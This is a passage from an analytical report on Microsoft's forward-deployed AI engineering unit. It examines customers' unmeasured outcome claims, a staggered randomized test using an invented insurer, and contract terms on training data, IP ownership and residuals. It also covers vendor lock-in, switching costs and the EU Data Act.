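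Siemens and Core42 appeared on the unit's web page soon after the launch. Microsoft's engineers helped Siemens improve Teamcenter Copilot, an AI assistant in the software Siemens sells to manufacturers for managing product development. The executive who runs the Siemens business that sells the software says on the page that the assistant helps customers make quicker and better-informed decisions, but he doesn't say how much quicker or how anyone judged the decisions.

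Core42, a cloud and AI company based in Abu Dhabi, praised the engineers for helping to design its "sovereign" public cloud, a service that keeps data under a particular country's control. Sherif Tawfik, its chief business officer, said on Microsoft's page that they "challenged our thinking". This suggests that Core42 enjoyed working with them, but it doesn't show whether the company got a return on AI. Microsoft had removed the quote by November, but companies change their websites for many reasons, so this isn't evidence that anything went wrong.

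### Customers that Microsoft has added since the launch

The later version of Microsoft's page has new quotes from McKesson, Northern Trust and BMW. At Biologics by McKesson, which supplies cancer drugs and other specialist treatments, the engineers helped build an agent that works on appeals against denied insurance claims. McKesson's nurses say it "will reduce" this work from hours to minutes. That is a forecast, though from people who know the job well. McKesson could easily check it by timing the appeals. It should also count how many succeed, because patients would be worse off if the nurses wrote appeals faster but won fewer.

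Northern Trust's chief operating officer, Pete Cherecwich, says the engineers sped up a product the bank might otherwise have given a lower priority. This is plausible, since even companies with good programmers rarely have enough of them for every project. But Cherecwich doesn't name the product or say how much revenue it brings in. If the bank had good reasons to give it a lower priority, finishing it sooner may not be worth much.

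A BMW executive says the carmaker and Microsoft explored new ways to solve complex problems, but doesn't name a system they built.

In October, Nadella also credited the engineers with helping customers use Microsoft Discovery, a platform for scientific research. His example was the French company Saint-Gobain, which used it to speed up the development of low-carbon building materials. He didn't say how much time it saved.

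| Customer | Task | System | Result claimed | Who measured it, and against what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSEG | Answering questions about companies and markets | AI Search, with links to sources | Faster answers that users can verify | No measurement given |
| Novo Nordisk | Testing ideas on past trial data | Agent that writes and runs statistical code | From 5–10 ideas a quarter to more than 50 | Team leader's estimate, compared with his estimate of earlier capacity |
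| Land O'Lakes | Advice on protecting crops | Oz, an assistant that draws on an 800-page guide | "Measurable outcomes" | No measurement given |
| Unilever | Orders, coupons and disputes | "Touchless" agent system | "Measurable outcomes", perhaps from other work | No measurement given |
| Siemens | Product development | Improved Teamcenter Copilot | Quicker, better-informed decisions | No measurement given |
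| Core42 | Sovereign public cloud | Help with the design | Praise for the partnership | No measurement given |
| McKesson | Appeals against denied insurance claims | Denial Appeal Agent | Hours of work reduced to minutes | Nurses' forecast, with no timed baseline |
| Northern Trust | Not stated | Not stated | Faster launch and revenue | Executive's opinion, with no figures |
| BMW | Industrial and engineering problems | Not stated | New approaches explored | No measurement given |
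| Saint-Gobain | Low-carbon building materials | Microsoft Discovery | Faster development | No measurement given |

Some of these customers may have better figures but keep them private. A bank, for example, has little reason to tell competitors how much money a new product makes. Other Microsoft customers do publish numbers. Althoff's review of fiscal 2026 describes 15 customers, and only the account of Novo Nordisk mentions forward-deployed engineers. ASM, which makes equipment for chip factories, used Microsoft's Security Copilot to cut the time needed to investigate a compromised laptop from 25 minutes to eight. Grandiose Supermarkets says an AI shopping assistant raised the share of shoppers who buy something by 31%.

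Embedded engineers may have worked on some of these projects. But the figures show that customers can measure results against a clear baseline, and a company that promises measurable outcomes should be able to show more of them. Even Grandiose's figure would be hard to interpret if it compares shoppers who used the assistant with those who didn't, because someone who asks for a recipe may already plan to buy the ingredients.

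### How to test whether the engineers are worth hiring

Microsoft's randomized Copilot experiment was a much better test, but it tested a different product. Embedded engineers are harder to study with a randomized experiment because they change how a whole office works, so the experiment has to compare offices instead of individual workers.

The invented insurer settles its 10,000 monthly claims in 12 offices of equal size. It draws lots to choose the six that get the engineers and their agent first. While the other six wait, they receive the same general AI tools and training.

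Staggering the starts separates the engineers' effect from changes that affect every office. Suppose the cost of settling a claim falls from $24 to $12 in the first six offices. Over the same months, it falls from $24 to $20 in the waiting offices because of better AI models and simpler claims from a mild winter. The engineers then saved $8 a claim, not the full $12, because costs would have fallen by $4 without them.

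Drawing lots prevents managers from starting with their best offices, which might have improved anyway. It also makes it possible to calculate how easily luck could explain the result. There are 924 ways to choose six offices out of 12, so if the engineers made no difference, the first six would have only about a 0.1% chance of being the six best. With four offices and two early starts, the chance would be one in six. So a customer with only a few offices can't learn much from this test alone, but Microsoft could combine the results from many customers.

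The waiting offices need the same general tools because the insurer wants to know whether the engineers are worth hiring, not whether AI is useful. A stricter test would also give the waiting offices as much money as the engineers cost, to spend on a consultancy or their own programmers, so the insurer could learn whether Microsoft's engineers are better than the alternatives.

It would have to keep the two groups fairly separate. If the engineers discover that two repair firms list their drying equipment twice, someone will probably tell the waiting offices. That would help the insurer but make the engineers look less useful than they were.

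The insurer should choose its main measure before the engineers arrive. If it doesn't, a manager could wait for the results and report whichever number looked best, such as faster processing even if disputes had also increased. The government did much the same with NHS England's 43-minute figure. A good measure would be the full cost of settling a claim correctly, including the engineers' fees.

The insurer also needs at least three months of records from before the work starts, so that the comparison doesn't rely on memory. Its internal auditors should calculate the result, because neither Microsoft nor the manager who hired the engineers is neutral. They should include every office that started, even if its project failed, to avoid repeating the problem with counting only completed projects.

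Finally, the insurer should measure the cost again a year after the engineers leave. While the engineers are in the office, they may fix the agent's mistakes themselves, and claims handlers may try harder because they know someone is watching. A later check shows whether the system works without the engineers and gives slow gains time to appear.

This last check makes the test expensive. If the engineers stay for six months, some offices have to wait 18 months so that there is still a group to compare with. The agent saved $14.90 a claim after its revision. At that rate, six waiting offices would miss out on about $1.3 million. If four of them started after six months and only two waited the full 18, the loss would fall to about $745,000, but chance would affect the final comparison more. The loss would also be smaller if the engineers couldn't have served all 12 offices at once, and waiting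 would save money if the system didn't work.

For a single $600,000 system, the test could easily cost more than the answer is worth. It makes more sense for a customer planning ten such systems. It makes the most sense for Microsoft, which is putting $2.5 billion into the approach and could offer a discount to customers who agree to wait.

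## Whether customers can keep their know-how and change supplier

Even a successful project could hurt a customer later. Microsoft might use what it learned to help the customer's competitors, or leaving Microsoft might cost so much that the customer stays despite a better offer, known as lock-in. Althoff addressed both risks when he launched Frontier Company, promising that customers' knowledge would stay protected and that Microsoft wouldn't tie them to a single AI model.

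### The training pledge and the contract

In Microsoft's announcement, Althoff called the protection of customers' data, intellectual property and competitive advantage "non-negotiable". He wrote that "none of it is used to train models", but qualified this with "in ways that commoditize what differentiates them in their industry."

Taken literally, the qualifier allows some training. Microsoft could train a model on the invented insurer's claims as long as this didn't reveal what sets the insurer apart, and someone would have to decide what that is. The insurer might think its way of spotting bad repair estimates is special, while Microsoft might think every insurer does much the same.

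Microsoft's contract terms are stricter than Althoff's pledge. Under its *For Online Services* terms, as of July 2026, Microsoft's generative AI services may not use customers' data to train any foundation model (a large, general-purpose model) unless the customer gives documented instructions. Whatever the AI produces for a customer also counts as that customer's data. For the models it sells directly through Foundry, including OpenAI's, Microsoft promises not to share prompts, outputs or training data with the models' developers. A customer that dislikes the qualifier in Althoff's pledge can rely on these terms instead.

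Microsoft's data protections don't cover everything in Foundry equally. In April, a customer named Meyer (2026) pointed out on Microsoft's support forum that Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and that Anthropic processed the data. A Microsoft moderator, SRILAKSHMI C (2026), told another customer in May that Anthropic doesn't train on this data by default. That is reassuring, but a customer should check that its contract includes this promise. Microsoft's main data protection agreement also excludes Bing searches that agents make through Foundry.

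Microsoft's terms also bar customers from generating output expressly to train models that do substantially the same job as its AI services, with some exceptions for models it sells through Foundry. A model that only checks water-damage claims would probably be allowed, but a general office assistant might not be. Yet according to PPC Land, Nadella's July essay criticized AI suppliers for imposing "restrictive terms on distillation", which means training one model on another's output.

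### Who owns what the engineers build

Customers will keep the results of Frontier Company's work, according to *Microsoft launches firm to help companies adopt AI*, a Reuters report published by KSL. But they might not own those results. Under Microsoft's *Professional Services* terms of June 2026, a customer received a permanent licence to use and modify what Microsoft's engineers delivered, but only for its own internal business. It could not sell the work or make it available to others.

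On those terms, LogicGate could not have sold other companies the agent Ode built for it. The insurer might have needed Microsoft's permission to show the code to a rival supplier hired to move the system.

These were default terms, which a separate agreement could replace. LSEG and Siemens sell products that include the engineers' work, so they presumably negotiated broader rights. Microsoft changed the defaults on August 1, a month after the launch. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists new terms on who owns some of the intellectual property created during a project, but not how those terms divide ownership. A customer therefore has to check the full terms in force when it signs.

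Large customers that want to own what they develop with Microsoft have a precedent. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft outlines approach to intellectual property* reported in 2018 that Microsoft said customers would own the patents and industrial design rights in technology they developed with it. Suppliers more often keep the rights and give the customer a licence, according to Data Center Knowledge (2018). Microsoft gave the example of a South Korean hospital that had helped create an AI system for tracking surgeons' hand movements and planned to sell it to other hospitals.

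Owning the code doesn't settle who may use the ideas behind it. Under the June terms, whoever volunteered "Feedback" gave the other side a permanent, free licence to use it and to sell products containing it. Microsoft defined Feedback to include "expertise and knowledge, including industry knowhow". Confidentiality terms elsewhere in a contract may limit this. But if a claims handler told a Microsoft engineer how repair firms pad their estimates, Microsoft could argue that it was free to build a check for padding into a product for every insurer.

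The June terms also let Microsoft use technical information from projects to improve its products, provided it didn't identify the customer or disclose confidential information. Microsoft will probably do this, because Althoff wants customer projects to expose gaps that his product teams can fill. It could do so without training a model, and the training pledge wouldn't prevent that.

Customers could take on an extra risk by accepting free engineering work, because the June terms limited Microsoft's liability for work it didn't charge for to $5,000 in direct damages. Breaches of confidentiality were generally exempt from the limit, unless they concerned data the customer had supplied for the project.

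### What engineers remember

Suppose one of the insurer's Microsoft engineers moves to a project at a competitor. Even after returning every file, she can still remember that two repair firms list their drying equipment twice, and she will know to check for the duplicates when she sees their estimates again.

Contracts often deal with this through a residuals clause, which lets people use what they remember without notes or files. In *K Notes Microsoft Partner Agreement*, which covers Microsoft's contract with its partners rather than its customers, Bloom (2021) calls it an "anti-lobotomy clause". He suggests unaided memory as the dividing line but warns that it won't always work. One problem for the insurer is that its most valuable facts may be short enough to memorize.

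Microsoft's August changes included terms on residuals, so customers should read them closely. Customers can ask to exclude trade secrets from these terms and list the most sensitive ones, such as pricing rules and fraud checks. They can also ask Microsoft to keep named engineers off projects at named competitors for, say, six months. This would cost Microsoft little if the engineer were a programmer who could work at a hospital instead. But if an insurance specialist who costs $250,000 a year had no other work for those six months, it would cost Microsoft $125,000, and Microsoft would probably want the customer to pay.

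Such a clause would still be hard to enforce. The insurer would have to notice that a competitor had started checking for duplicate equipment, then prove that the competitor hadn't thought of it independently.

Customers also benefit from what engineers have learned on earlier jobs. Althoff offers banks people with 20 years in banking, who mostly learned the business at other banks. An insurer that wants such experience can't reasonably expect Microsoft's staff to learn nothing from its project. It makes more sense for the insurer to let them reuse general skills, such as how to test a claims agent, and to protect specific facts about its business.

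### Changing the model

Nadella recommends that companies keep their knowledge outside the model to avoid depending on one AI supplier. On Microsoft's July earnings call, he said that "you've got to keep your harness separate from the model". The harness is the software around a model that supplies its context, memory and tools.

In the insurer's system, the harness would hold the rules about repair firms, the records of past corrections and the connections to policy databases. When a claim arrives, the harness collects the relevant facts and sends them to the model, which proposes a payment. The harness records whether a handler changed the proposal. Microsoft says the models it sells through Foundry do not themselves store prompts or answers. The insurer can therefore send the same facts to a different model without losing what its system has learned.

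Being able to change models protects a customer if one becomes unavailable. Nolan reported in July that a US government decision to block access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models had made companies consider using more than one supplier. Nadella also told investors that a company may need another model when one refuses a task. Althoff told Reuters that when Microsoft built Copilot, "we made a mistake by binding it to OpenAI models ...", according to KSL.

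But a new model may make different mistakes even with the same harness. Suppose a cheaper model cuts the insurer's computing cost from $1.60 to $0.80 a claim. Each wrong proposal costs $30 to redo, so the saving disappears if the error rate rises from 5% to about 7.7%.

The insurer's 500 test claims are barely enough to check this. A model with a true error rate of 5% would usually show a rate between about 3% and 7% on them by chance. With 5,000 claims, the range would be about 4.4% to 5.6%. The insurer's growing record of corrected claims is therefore one of the most useful things it can own when changing models.

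Models may also become harder to swap. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are building products around their models, and that the distinction between a model and its harness (the software around it) is becoming less clear. If a model works best in its maker's harness, it may perform less well for a customer that uses it in Microsoft's.

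### Changing the platform

Nadella's design makes it easier for customers to leave OpenAI or Anthropic, but not to leave Microsoft. Customers still need a platform to run the harness on, and Microsoft would like them to use Foundry. Hood told investors that demand for Azure was growing "no matter what model is chosen". Microsoft can therefore offer a wide choice of models with little risk to its cloud income.

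Nadella's advice can be good for customers, but several writers have noticed how well it also suits Microsoft. Nolan calls him "a bit self-serving", and Battelle Media's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform* (2026) says his design conveniently requires companies to rely on suppliers like Microsoft. Nadella is fairly open about this, saying in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* that Microsoft had a shot at being "a trusted purveyor of a platform".

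How hard it is to leave depends on the parts of the system:

- Data is fairly easy to move if it sits in a common format. PostgreSQL, for example, is an open-source database that other clouds also offer. Data in Cosmos DB, Microsoft's own database, may need more conversion.
- Prompts and test sets are mostly text and files, so the insurer can copy them. It may have to rewrite the software that scores the tests.
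- Usage records can move only if someone saved them. Foundry has an optional feature that stores prompts and answers for later testing or training, so the insurer should decide early whether to turn it on.
- Tuned model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may have to stay behind. In Foundry's older portal, customers can't download models that they have tuned for Microsoft to host as a pay-per-token service, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*. They can download some untuned models and run them anywhere. A customer that leaves can take its training examples and tune another model, but it pays for the training again.
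- Connectors between the agent and other systems vary. Those that use the open Model Context Protocol should need less work than those built for one Microsoft product.
- Agent identities and permissions need rebuilding. Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, builds on a company's existing Microsoft security and identity tools. The insurer can export a list of what its agent may do, but someone has to set up each permission again and get it approved.

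Moving the insurer's agent to a new platform might take 24 weeks of an engineer's time. The estimates below are invented and assume the same AI model is available there.

| Part of the insurer's system | Can it move? | Engineer-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Claims data | Yes, with some conversion | 3 |
| Prompts and written rules | Yes | 1 |
| Test set | Yes, with new scoring software | 1 |
| Usage records and corrections | Yes, if saved | 2 |
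| Tuned weights | Often not, but the insurer has none | 0 |
| Connectors | Partly | 6 |
| Software that runs the agent's steps | Partly | 6 |
| Identity and permissions | No, rebuild and approve again | 5 |
| Total | | 24 |

At $5,000 a week, the move would cost $120,000, a fifth of what the system cost to build. The insurer spends $16,000 a month on computing, so a competitor would have to charge about 31% less for the insurer to recover the cost of moving within two years. Microsoft could therefore charge considerably more than a competitor before the insurer had a good financial reason to leave.

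### Shelton's warning about architecture

Lane Shelton thinks embedded engineers make this problem worse. Shelton told Foley that when an engineer helps design a customer's AI systems, "that's Microsoft's roadmap being installed as your architecture." An engineer who knows Microsoft's products well will naturally build with them, including ones Microsoft hopes to develop further. The customer may then have to follow Microsoft's plans, even if they don't suit its business.

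Microsoft replies that its platform is open. Nadella told investors that its catalogue holds more than 11,000 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. He also said the number of customers building with models from several suppliers had grown fivefold since the start of the year. Levi Strauss, for example, uses both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in Foundry.

This addresses being stuck with one model, but Shelton's complaint is about everything around the model. In the announcement, Althoff rejected dependence on "a single technology vendor" as well as on a single model. Yet on its page for the unit, Microsoft promises customers choice and control through a platform made up entirely of its own products: Copilot, Fabric, Foundry, Agent 365 and Azure.

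Using one supplier's products can be reasonable because they often work together with less effort. A company that already uses Microsoft to manage its employees' access may also find it safer to manage its AI agents the same way. Amazon's engineers build on AWS for similar reasons. The insurer should object only if leaving would cost more than the convenience is worth.

An engineer's choices can change that price. If the insurer's engineers used open protocols for the connectors and wrote the agent's steps in ordinary code, moving those two parts might take four weeks instead of 12. The whole move would then cost $80,000, and a competitor would need to be only about 21% cheaper. The insurer could ask for both designs before work starts, with estimates of what each would cost to build and to leave. If the portable version cost an extra $15,000, it might be worth buying even if the customer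 expected to stay, because a believable threat to leave helps in renewal negotiations.

### The EU Data Act

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, also gives customers in the European Union some help. It requires cloud providers to let them switch to another provider or move to their own servers. The act covers any provider that serves customers in the EU, so BMW and Siemens could use it with Microsoft, but Land O'Lakes couldn't use it for its American operations.

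A contract can't require more than two months' notice before a switch begins. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete it, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. The customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Until January 12, 2027, providers may charge no more than the switch costs them. From that date, they can't charge for switching, including for transferring the data out.

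The end of these charges will probably make little difference to the insurer. If it has 50 terabytes of claims and photographs, and the transfer costs eight cents a gigabyte, it would save $4,000, compared with the $120,000 it has to spend on engineers. Companies with much larger archives would save more. A company that uses two clouds at once may still have to pay the provider's costs for moving data between them.

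The Data Act gives customers a right to the data they put in, the output they get, and related data their use generates. This should include the insurer's claims and many of its usage records. But the right excludes material protected by the provider's or another company's intellectual property rights or trade secrets, so a customer probably couldn't use it to demand the weights of a tuned OpenAI model.

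What help a provider must give also depends on the service. For basic computing, such as rented servers, it must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new provider. For a platform such as Foundry, it has to provide open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format, but it doesn't have to make an agent work on AWS.

Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from several of these rules, including the ban on switching charges, if the provider doesn't sell them widely. A system that Frontier Company designed and hosted for the insurer might qualify, although the standard Azure services it runs on would still be covered. The provider has to tell the customer about these exemptions before they sign. The law also allows penalties for ending a contract early, and it doesn't cover what engineers remember from their work for a customer.

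### Contract terms to ask for

A customer can ask for better protection than Microsoft's default terms or the Data Act provide:

- Microsoft won't train any model on the customer's data, corrections or project records without written permission. The promise has no qualifier and names any outside model supplier that handles the data.
- The customer owns the prompts, tests, rules and code written for it. Microsoft keeps the tools it brought to the project, but the customer may use them permanently and let another supplier maintain them.
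- Nothing that employees tell the engineers counts as Feedback unless the customer agrees in writing.
- The residuals clause excludes listed trade secrets, and the engineers who learn them stay away from named competitors for a fixed period.
- Microsoft accepts meaningful liability for mishandling project data, even if it provides the engineers for free.
- The customer can export its usage records every month, and Microsoft will help it leave at a price set in advance.
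- The signed agreement overrides later changes to Microsoft's standard terms. In a conflict, the June terms gave priority to whichever terms were "most current".

Large customers will find it easier to get these terms than small ones. Shelton's advice implies that Microsoft has more reason to compromise before a customer renews its cloud contract than afterwards.

The insurer should also test a change of supplier before it needs one. It could hold back part of the fee until Microsoft's engineers have run the agent with a second model and the insurer's own staff have rebuilt a small version of it outside Azure. If the test took three weeks of an engineer's time, it would cost $15,000. A missing usage record or a connector that works only with Microsoft's products would be much cheaper to fix while the people who built the system were still working there.
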